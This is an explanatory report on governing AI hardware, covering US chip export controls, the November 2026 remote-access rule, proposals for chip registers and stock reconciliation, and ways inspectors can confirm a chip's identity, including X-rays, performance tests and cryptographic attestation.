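# Tracking, Inspecting and Detecting AI Hardware to Limit Who Can Build Capable Systems

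## The hardware behind an AI system and where it can be checked

Controls on AI hardware are the rules, records and technical checks that a government, manufacturer or treaty body uses to try to decide who may buy, move, hold and run the processors AI systems need. They rely on the fact that building a capable model takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects that have to be made, shipped, installed and eventually discarded. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have proposed going much further, with registers of every chip, inspections of data centres and limits on the computing power that one person or firm may hold.

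### What goes into an AI system

The central component is the AI chip, a processor built to do the parallel arithmetic needed to train a model (the long computation that produces it) and to run it afterwards. It is also called an accelerator or a data-centre GPU, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. The chip can work only as fast as data reaches it, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor in the same package. An AI server commonly holds eight of these chips on a shared board, along with general-purpose processors, ordinary memory and a power supply. Training a large model takes many servers in a building that can power and cool them, joined by network equipment fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one calculation.

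Only some of these parts are specialised. AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and the boards and links that join chips at full speed have few makers and few uses outside AI and scientific computing. The host processors, ordinary memory, storage, racks, power supplies and fans are common computer goods, so restricting them would also affect offices and hospitals. Gaming cards fall between these two groups. They can match data-centre chips in raw arithmetic but exchange data with one another more slowly, as a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. Some buyers seek both kinds of chip. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800 data-centre chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards.

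The power that AI hardware draws indicates its scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw about 25.5 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, and the paper suggests perhaps a few dozen. Thirty-two chips would fill four servers and draw about 41 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of 35 American homes.

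Consumer hardware is a poor substitute for specialised parts when training a model on the scale of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. According to a rough calculation in an Asterisk essay, matching the computation used to train GPT-3 would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month, and the laptops would cost $24 million. The original training probably cost between $4 million and $12 million, and by 2023 the price had fallen below $1 million. The calculation also leaves out the slow connections between laptops, which made the arrangement infeasible when the essay was published. The disadvantage is smaller for anyone who only wants to run a small model.

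### Why hardware is a point of control

Sastry and colleagues base their argument for controlling hardware on four properties. Large installations are *detectable* because they draw tens of megawatts, need permits and a grid connection, and can cover several football fields. Chips are *excludable* because whoever holds them can deny others access, if necessary by unplugging the network cable, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to others. Chips are also *quantifiable* because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with more advanced processes. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC depends, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

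The same work rates the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on each property. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
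| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The last row matters most for anyone who hopes to control AI after training. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored as a file. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, and an owner who publishes it cannot take it back. Algorithms spread even more easily, and Sastry and colleagues point to the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method.

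The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put certain model weights on the export control list, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the government removed the entry in November 2026, in the same act that widened the controls on chips. This is limited evidence that weights can't be controlled, because nobody tested whether that part of the rule could work. The rule was mainly a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, and the government dropped it amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

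The argument for hardware also has gaps. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial premises, and finding one does not reveal which models run there. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on computing power will be less effective against small deployments, especially once a model's weights are freely available. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: verifying a chip's use after its sale, noticing when it passes through a third country, and stopping a buyer from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips.

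### What US export controls cover

The United States has the most developed controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs and enforces. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, the BIS rules of 7 October 2022 aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain certain high-end chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. BIS revised the rules in October 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* traces how the restrictions spread from chips to the tools that make them, and then to the components of those tools. High-bandwidth memory now has its own entry on the control list. The rules define a controlled AI chip by its performance and concentrate on data-centre products, with exceptions for consumer ones. By the autumn of 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers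 containing them, to about 40 countries, and to any company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Washington has also relaxed its policy by deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, credit that decision with easing Chinese firms' shortage of computing power in the short term. A further rule, in November 2026, added five countries and extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

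### The route of one chip

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. There are no chips to count yet, but the foundry can ask who the customer is and what the chip is for. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out procedures for this check, for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. Morrison Foerster explains that under this rule BIS presumes certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre products, and the manufacturer must overcome that presumption before it may treat them otherwise. A customer that lies about its identity or purpose can do great damage because foundry orders are so large. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei bought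 more than two million chips through front companies.

The foundry then prints many copies of the design on each silicon wafer. The number of wafers it holds sets an upper limit on how many chips can exist. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors visit foundries to establish how much they produce. Asterisk put the number of factories able to make advanced AI chips at fewer than two dozen in 2023, so foundries are probably the easiest place in the chain to get a complete count.

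Next, a packaging firm or the foundry's own packaging plant cuts up the wafers, joins the processors to their memory and tests the result. The chip count becomes exact at this stage because failed chips are removed. It can be checked against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, since a plant cannot finish more packages than it has memory for. CNAS (2026) argues that stronger controls on this memory, together with location checks, would help keep scarce supplies from unauthorised users. Manufacturers give each finished chip a unique number, which Asterisk describes as relatively hard to remove. A chip register would use that number to identify each controlled chip and record its owner and location.

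The chip next goes to a server manufacturer such as Dell or Super Micro. The manufacturer can record which chips it installs in each server. It needs to do so before closing the server, because anyone reading a chip's number afterwards must open the server or query the chip electronically.

After this the route gets harder to follow. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass from the server manufacturer to a distributor and then to a reseller, and every sale is an opportunity for diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user other than the one approved. Each seller can check its buyer, customs officers can compare a shipment with its papers, and investigators can follow suspicious freight. Reason's *Trump's Tracking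 of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices into selected shipments. Companies once sent employees to watch a production run and accompany the sealed crates to their destination. This method is impractical for millions of chips, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls it expensive and open to abuse.

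In the data centre, the operator holds the chip, often for years. Officials can make an end-use check, which is a visit to confirm who has a controlled item and how it is being used, and technical methods can remotely check the chip's approximate location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little by itself, because a GPU in Singapore may serve an American company's regional customers or belong to an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound for how chips are used, but weaker for simple diversion, where a chip sold for Singapore is found elsewhere or cannot be found at all. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads of this kind.

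Eventually the operator sells the chip second-hand or scraps it. Asterisk calls for a register that also covers damaged and retired chips. Otherwise, an owner could report a working chip as broken and pass it on. A check at this stage would need proof that the chip was destroyed, or a new register entry for its new owner.

According to Tavenner's interview, BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas end-use checks. It does not currently follow chips along this route, and these sources cover only particular points in the supply chain, leaving long stretches between them unobserved.

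### Three kinds of unauthorised system

Which checkpoint matters depends on who is breaking the rules. Writing on the subject often does not distinguish between a state that obtains chips abroad, a firm that exceeds its permission and a small group that assembles a system privately.

A state that lacks chips, or a company acting with its tolerance, has to import them or install them in a third country. It wants large quantities and can pay intermediaries. Foreign inspectors also cannot enter the state's territory without the state's permission. Nearly all the recorded evidence concerns this situation. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten schemes for smuggling AI chips into China, and such cases provide most of what researchers know about false buyers and relabelled freight.

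A firm may buy all its chips lawfully and declare the building that houses them, yet still exceed its permission through the number of chips it has, the customers it serves or the computation it runs. Wasil and colleagues therefore distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs, which can take place at a known site. Customs checks do not help here, but inspections and usage records might. A firm also has premises, assets and employees who may disclose the breach. American law has begun to cover this situation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if the use of their computing power changes.

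A small group that builds a system at home or in a rented unit may never send anything across a border. It can buy hardware in its own country, from several sellers or second-hand, and export rules do not cover ordinary domestic sales. If it only wants to run a model whose weights it has downloaded, the few dozen chips and 41 kilowatts in the earlier example may be enough, and such a site does not look like a data centre from the air. The group may not need to own chips at all, since most AI development happens on rented ones.

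Evidence from export smuggling applies only partly to this last case. A front company or a false statement of use would deceive a domestic seller much as it deceives an exporter, but the clues from customs records, shipping routes and volume would mostly be missing. Ansari treats well-resourced non-state actors as a separate class of adversary from companies and states, but the enforcement record contains little about them. Feldgoise says present enforcement aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, and an order for four servers is small by that standard.

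## Checking buyers and registering chips

Smuggling rings and private groups both must buy hardware from someone, so the sale is an early chance to stop them. The seller can run a know-your-customer check, and some sales also require a government licence. Both assess the buyer only at the time of purchase. A chip register is meant to track who holds the chips and where they are after that.

### A purchase, step by step

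Suppose a young data-centre company in Malaysia asks a reseller for 100 AI servers, which hold 800 H100s. The reseller first collects the company's registration papers, address and directors' names, and compares them with government lists of restricted parties, chiefly the US Entity List. This catches a restricted firm that buys under its own name, but it does little against a new shell company, which has legal papers but no real business, because its name is new too. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that in November 2026 BIS listed seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand over the risk of diversion. Three had "Megaspeed" in their names, but a search for that name would have missed the other four, which had names such as Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions.

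A reseller needs to know who owns the company buying its chips, up to the ultimate parent. Tracing ownership exposes subsidiaries that a restricted firm holds openly, but a buyer can hide its owner by using nominees, who hold shares or sign papers for someone else, or a chain of holding companies in places that keep ownership secret. American law on such subsidiaries is also unsettled. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended it that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed firm's subsidiary is not covered by the listing merely because of who owns it.

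The reseller then checks the order itself. A hundred servers draw just over one megawatt, so the reseller can ask where the company will put them, who will supply the electricity, how the company will pay and which customers have signed up. A two-person firm with no building should fail this check. The fullest version of the check was a US scheme that approved foreign data centres in advance. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants had to list their current and potential customers, disclose dealings with parties on five government lists, and describe who could enter the building or log in to its systems. BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026.

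A patient buyer can satisfy the reseller by renting real space and power for a few months. It can also split the order. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, and this order comes to about a tenth of that. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule addressed split orders by limiting how much computing power each final recipient could receive a year without a full licence. The limit was equal to about 1,700 H100s, and BIS would have counted shipments from all exporters and through all intermediaries towards it. But no single exporter can see the others' sales, and a buyer with ten shell companies would have counted as ten recipients, which together could have received about 17,000 chips a year.

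If the sale needs a licence, officials review the application using intelligence that a reseller lacks. They can also attach conditions. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users and an outside laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. It also caps sales of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Licensing catches buyers whom the government already suspects. It is weaker against an unknown company that lies about how it will use the chips, and it does nothing when a buyer arranges a sale that needs no licence.

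At delivery, the reseller can confirm that the servers reached the address on the licence. The billing address is a poor guide to where chips end up. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics, gives 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip sales revenue but used only 1% of the chips. Singapore's prime minister explained that most chips recorded as sold to the country go straight elsewhere. Such trade is usually lawful, but its volume makes a false delivery harder to spot in the paperwork. A delivery check also shows only where the servers are on that day. US officials made an on-site check at Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, some months after Singapore had opened an investigation into possible false declarations, and BIS listed the firm only in November 2026.

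The last step is to require notice of resale through a clause in the sales contract that obliges the buyer to tell the reseller before it resells the servers. An honest company will comply, but a shell company can ignore the clause or dissolve. Its owners can also sell the company with the servers still in it. On paper, the chips' owner and address stay the same, but people the reseller never checked now control them.

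Export rules do not bind a domestic seller, but it could still ask who the buyer is and what the machines are for. Comparing the order with the buyer's business would seldom give a reason to refuse, though, because four servers would suit a small research firm or a university department.

### The US rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to push these checks further down the chain. The interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Its two main parts cover where chips go and whom they serve.

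The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Malaysian company in the example would now need a licence to buy its servers and another to resell them to a neighbour. Firms with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties under the rule.

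The other part requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in another arms-embargoed country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so 758 H100s, or 95 full servers, would exceed the threshold. According to National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it, as would four racks of its GB300 system. BIS decides each licence application case by case and may allow a data centre to supply more than 12 million TPP.

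Suppliers must now check their customers' customers. A supplier has to obtain the data centre's own screening records, including details of any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of the firms that rent from it. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. This reverses the advantage that shell companies usually gain when sellers ask no questions. The Holland & Knight analysis adds that the rule also covers customers from outside China that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

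The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad because BIS treats a forbidden change of use as a transfer, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and filing an application by that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume".

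The threshold covers linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing its chips between two connected buildings. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add together what it supplies to separate restricted customers. If two Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s, each receives about 6.3 million TPP and together they receive 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence only if the two amounts are added together.

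BIS applies a different test under an older rule, which since 2023 has required exporters to get a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now interprets that phrase to include chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, the operator of a site with 100 chips could break the law by renting 51 of them to one Chinese firm, even though the site is far below the new threshold. BIS says this was always the law and invites companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

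The rule leaves some gaps. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content need no licence if the exporter files a report, but A&O Shearman note that this exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company might rent computing power there, and an American group can do so without being subject to the rule.

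The rule's success will depend largely on records kept by foreign data centres and governments, and some of these records barely exist. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His officials wanted the names to create registry records and monitor whether equipment later left the country.

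### What a chip register would record

Proposals for a chip register try to solve Malaysia's difficulty. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) wanted to verify that developers followed rules on large training runs. Inspecting known chips would be useless if a developer could build up a secret stock, so he proposed tracking chips from the factory and recording who owned each one. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald (2023) had a narrower purpose in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. They proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips and send inspectors to check a random sample. Convergence Analysis, a research group, considered a domestic requirement to register advanced chips in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024).

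CNAS, an American security think tank, proposed in 2025 that companies be required to notify the government when they export AI chips or transfer their ownership. Companies would have to do less than under a full register, and officials could assemble a register from the notices. But the notices would cover only chips that move after the requirement takes effect, so the government would still need declarations from everyone who already owns chips. The foundry visits that Wasil and colleagues propose could provide a total chip count to check those declarations against.

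Taken together, the proposals imply a register along these lines:

| Entry | Who reports it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip number and model | Chip manufacturer | After the final factory test |
| Server that holds the chip | Server manufacturer, later the operator | At assembly, repair or replacement |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Seller and buyer separately | At a sale, or when control of the owner changes |
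| Address | Operator | Before a move, and again on arrival |
| Condition: in use, spare, in repair or scrapped | Operator | At each change |

The register's most important feature is that sellers and buyers report separately. If a reseller reports sending 800 chips and the buyer reports receiving 720, officials can see the discrepancy within days without visiting a warehouse. The register also lists the owner's ultimate parent company, to cover chips that change hands when a whole company is sold. But the register contains only what people report, and a false number on a chip's casing would make its entry wrong from the start, so officials need some way to confirm each chip's identity electronically.

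The monthly reports in the November rule come closest to this in current American law, but they cover only shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries. Some Asian governments may go further. Singapore's prime minister said in November that his government tracks how data centres there deploy their chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) describes Malaysian authorities as struggling to enforce the new rules because they lack proper records on chip customers.

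Deciding who may read the register is harder than deciding what goes in it. If it were public, competitors could see how much computing power a firm has and thieves could see where to find it, but a secret register would be useless to an honest buyer of second-hand servers. One compromise is to give the enforcement agency the full record, let customs officers look up chips in a shipment, and let a prospective buyer check whether the seller is the registered owner, with only a yes or no in reply. An international register would need more bargaining, because a government may not want a rival to see the addresses of its military data centres. Governments could perhaps share totals and open individual entries only during an inspection.

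### Reconciling the stock

A register becomes a check on its owners when somebody compares it with the chips themselves. Take a firm that opens the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, transfers 1,500 to other owners and scraps 300. It should have

10,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 − 300 = 10,200 chips.

If inspectors count 10,120 chips, then 80 are missing, or 0.8% of the expected stock. That is enough for ten complete servers and two and a half times the 32 chips that might run one copy of a finished model, though many businesses would treat a loss of 0.8% as ordinary.

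For this reason, a percentage makes a bad threshold. An allowance of 1% would let this firm lose 102 chips without an inquiry, and would let a company with a million chips lose 10,000. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a plant's books with its stock of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses eight kilograms as its reference amount, because if roughly that much is missing, it can no longer rule out a bomb. The amount is based on what somebody could do with the missing material, so it does not grow with the size of the plant.

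Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which inspectors must often weigh or sample as a powder or liquid. Each chip is a separate, numbered object, so a count should have no measurement error. Any innocent gap must have a specific cause, such as a server in transit on the day of the count, a chip away for repair or a transfer that a clerk entered late. It seems reasonable to ask for an explanation of every missing chip and to send investigators when the number left unexplained reaches a low, fixed threshold. A threshold of eight chips, or one server, would be strict. Thirty-two would be more lenient, but it would allow a firm to lose almost enough chips for a small working system. Whatever the threshold, unexplained losses should carry forward from year to year, because otherwise a dishonest manager could remove seven chips a year indefinitely without reaching even the strict threshold.

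Matching each chip's number to the register matters as much as counting the chips. A firm that is 80 chips short could borrow 80 from a sister company for the day of the inspection, and the count would still come to 10,200. The register would reveal the loan because it lists those chips under another owner and address.

False scrap reports are more dangerous because they remove the gap between the firm's books and the inspectors' count. If the same firm sells 80 chips privately and reports 380 scrapped instead of 300, inspectors will find exactly the 10,120 chips its books show. An auditor could compare the scrap rate with that of similar firms. Suppose 2.5% of chips normally fail beyond repair in a year, or 300 of the 12,000 that passed through this firm's hands. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(12,000 × 0.025 × 0.975), or about 17 chips. A report of 380 is more than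 four and a half standard deviations above the average and ought to attract attention. A report of 330 is less than two standard deviations above it, and an auditor would probably let it pass. Yet those 30 extra chips are almost enough for the small system in the earlier example. Real failures also cluster, since a bad batch or a cooling fault can destroy many chips at once, and this gives a dishonest firm a ready excuse for a higher figure.

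Statistics can therefore help with large frauds but won't settle small ones. A scrapped chip should stay on the owner's account until an inspector or an approved recycler has read its number and seen it destroyed. This rule doesn't prevent false transfers. A firm can report selling 80 chips to a shell company run by the same people, and the shell can confirm the delivery. Their records will match, so someone has to count the shell's stock to discover the fraud. When a company that owns registered chips is being dissolved, inspectors should count the chips before the owners disappear.

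### The methamphetamine precedent

Nobody can yet measure the November rule's effect on the supply of chips, but there is better evidence from methamphetamine, another product that governments tried to control through its ingredients. Illegal producers in the United States long relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ordinary cold medicines. From 1989, federal law required sellers of the bulk chemicals to keep records and identify their buyers. Producers switched to tablets, which the law exempted, and Congress spent the 1990s closing the exemptions.

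*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects of the largest interruption to the supply of methamphetamine precursors. In mid-1995 the US authorities shut down two suppliers that may have provided half the country's precursors. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half, and drug use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were nearly back to theirs within eighteen months.

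James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu (2003) found that hospital admissions fell after federal rules covered the products that large laboratories used, while a rule aimed at small laboratories' products had little effect. Since 2006 federal law has also limited how much pseudoephedrine one person may buy, and pharmacies must check identification and keep a log. Buyers responded by sending many people to many pharmacies, each for a lawful amount, just as a chip buyer could divide an order among shell companies. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) studied state laws that put these medicines under tighter control. They found about a third fewer home laboratories but little sign that people used less methamphetamine. Producers in Mexico supplied the market instead, and later adopted a method that needs no pseudoephedrine.

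Some of this applies to chips. Closing a major supplier can cause a sudden shortage, and sellers' checks achieve little if buyers can switch to a product or shop that the rule doesn't cover. The recovery times apply much less. New sources of a common medicine appeared within months, but no smuggler can produce H100s in a secret foundry, so a replacement supply has to come from existing chips, weaker chips or rented computing power. But a data centre can use the same chips for years, while a laboratory must keep buying precursors, so a chip shortage would hurt someone who wants to expand far more than someone who already has enough.

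Home methamphetamine laboratories are the nearest parallel to a small group privately assembling an AI system, and the evidence from them is moderately encouraging. Limits on pharmacy sales closed many of these laboratories, but imports replaced what they had made, so the total supply of the drug hardly changed. That was a disappointment for methamphetamine control. If the aim is to stop particular people from building an AI system, however, having fewer small builders would count as a success even if the overall supply of chips stayed the same. The pharmacy limits covered every pharmacy in a state, but no comparable rule covers ordinary domestic sales of AI servers.

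## Confirming that a component is what its label says

A stock count is reliable only if each serial number is on the chip it was assigned to. An owner who has secretly sold 80 chips could replace them with dead boards or cheaper cards bearing the missing chips' serial numbers. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used dummy Super Micro servers in a similar way. Someone moving chips through customs is more likely to do the reverse and label a controlled chip as an ordinary one.

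An inspector needs to identify a part's model and, to check it against a register, the individual chip. The table lists seven kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for one eight-chip server, except the fingerprint time, which researchers have measured.

| Evidence | Equipment | Time | What a forger must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | Phone or barcode scanner | Seconds | A printed sticker |
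| Serial number on the chassis | Scanner and torch | A minute | A plate with a number from the register |
| Markings on the boards | Tools, magnifier, photographs of genuine parts | 15 to 30 minutes, with the server off | Printing and part numbers that agree with one another |
| X-ray image of the package | Laboratory X-ray machine, image of a genuine part | An hour or more, with the boards removed | The layout of the silicon, memory and connections |
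| Powered-on performance test | Power, cooling, a trusted computer | 10 minutes to an hour | The speed and memory of the claimed model |
| Attestation | A working server that supports it, checking software | Seconds, after a longer set-up | A signature made with the chip's secret key |
| Hardware fingerprint | A working server, earlier measurements of the same chip | About 3 seconds a run | The chip's own manufacturing quirks |

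### Labels, markings and X-rays

A carton label helps an inspector find the right entry in the register, but anyone with a printer can forge it. The serial number on the chassis is a little better because the server's manufacturer can look up which chips it installed. But that number identifies only the chassis, and an owner can replace the chips without changing it. Management software can list the serial numbers of the server's eight chips in seconds, but the operator controls that software and could alter the list.

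Opening the server lets the inspector compare many small details, and a forger has to get all of them right. *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, shows how hard the results can be to interpret. A buyer had acquired second-hand H100 cards of the PCIe type, which plug into a standard slot. The cards reported the device code 0x2330, but the documentation listed 0x2331 for that type and 0x2330 for the SXM5 version, which mounts on a server's shared board. Each card also had a warranty sticker over one screw, and the buyer didn't think factory-sealed cards had those. The cards otherwise looked fine, and the buyer couldn't tell by looking whether they were counterfeit, refurbished or genuine.

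Counterfeiters often take an old or cheap chip, sand off its markings and print better ones. To detect this, laboratories look for scratches under the new coating, wrong lettering and reused solder, then X-ray the part and compare its insides with a genuine sample. In 2012, *DOD Supply Chain* described how the US Government Accountability Office had posed as a buyer and bought 16 military-grade parts from online sellers. A laboratory suspected that all 12 parts with real part numbers were counterfeit. Sellers also supplied four parts whose numbers the investigators had invented. The exercise showed how easily a buyer could get fakes, but not how often the laboratory would wrongly reject a genuine part.

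The rate at which a test rejects genuine chips matters a great deal in a lawful data centre, where nearly all chips are genuine. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, of which 80 are dummies, and a test catches 95% of dummies but also rejects 1% of genuine chips. The test will flag 76 dummies and about 99 genuine chips. Running a second test on those 175 chips, with the same error rates but unrelated causes of error, would leave about 72 dummies and one genuine chip. Inspectors therefore gain more from two different cheap tests than from repeating one.

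An X-ray of the package works well for exposing crude dummies, since an empty casing has no silicon in it and a gaming card lacks an H100's high-bandwidth memory. But it can't distinguish one H100 from another, or a working H100 from most dead ones. A burnt-out H100 bought as scrap makes an excellent dummy because its markings and internal parts are real, which is another reason to destroy scrapped chips.

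### Tests with the power on

An inspector can detect a dead chip by giving it any task. In a performance test, the inspector's own computer sends the chip a calculation, times it, checks the answer and fills the chip's memory to confirm its size. A forger with weaker chips could forward the work to a real H100 in another building, so the inspector should first disconnect the server from outside networks.

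Some tests also check how a chip rounds numbers. GPUs of different designs can add a long list of numbers in different orders, which changes the last few digits of the result. Software can condense those digits into a short code. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using such a code to scramble data throughout a GPU's memory, so that the wrong type of machine would give a wrong answer or take a suspicious amount of time.

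The code identifies a type of chip, but different types can share a code. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists codes from many Nvidia cards. The A40, a data-centre card, had the same code as the RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card, when both ran the same software. An H100's code changed when the software version did. An inspector would have to fix the software in advance, and even then could not rely on the code to separate a controlled card from an exempt one. With the software fixed, the results are at least repeatable. In *how a bug of ai hardware may become a feature for ai* (2025), an experimenter ran AI models in dozens of set-ups and found that nearly all gave bit-for-bit identical results when the settings stayed the same.

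Outsiders can sometimes infer the hardware without entering the building. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, distinguished between GPU types with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they had access to the model's internals. With only its outputs, their accuracy was at most three times that of random guessing. In November 2026, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, in Tom's Hardware, described a method for finding traces of the training hardware in a model's published weights. It relies on the number of execution units, the small processors inside a GPU, which is 132 in Nvidia's Hopper chips and 148 or 152 in Blackwell chips. News reports call this fingerprinting too, but it identifies only a family of chips, not who used them or where, so it can't confirm that a particular chip is the one listed in the register.

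Performance tests also fail to show when an accurately labelled part could do more than its label states. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* explains that Nvidia sold a cryptocurrency-mining card containing the same silicon as its A100 data-centre chip, with much of it disabled.

### Attestation

Attestation can distinguish one H100 from another because the manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip at the factory. Each secret key has a matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not make them. The manufacturer keeps a record of the public keys or issues a signed certificate for each one.

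The chipmaker Infineon already uses factory keys to prove where its chips came from. One of its directors, Erik Wood, told Semiconductor Engineering that a customer must obtain a certificate online before taking over a chip's security settings. The customer can then check that the chip's memory contains nothing unexpected. In 2020 Infineon considered adding location tracking, with final programming in isolated rooms at a subcontractor, but this would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5.

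During an inspection, the inspector's computer sends the chip a long random number as a challenge. The chip adds information about itself, such as the version of its built-in software, signs the whole message with its secret key and sends it back. The computer must generate a new number each time. Otherwise, an owner could record a genuine chip's reply, sell the chip and play the recording at the next inspection.

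The inspector's computer checks the signature with the public key, then checks the manufacturer's record to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn it. Finally, the inspector looks up the chip in the register. A genuine H100 passes attestation even if the register lists it in another country, but its owner still has to explain why it isn't there.

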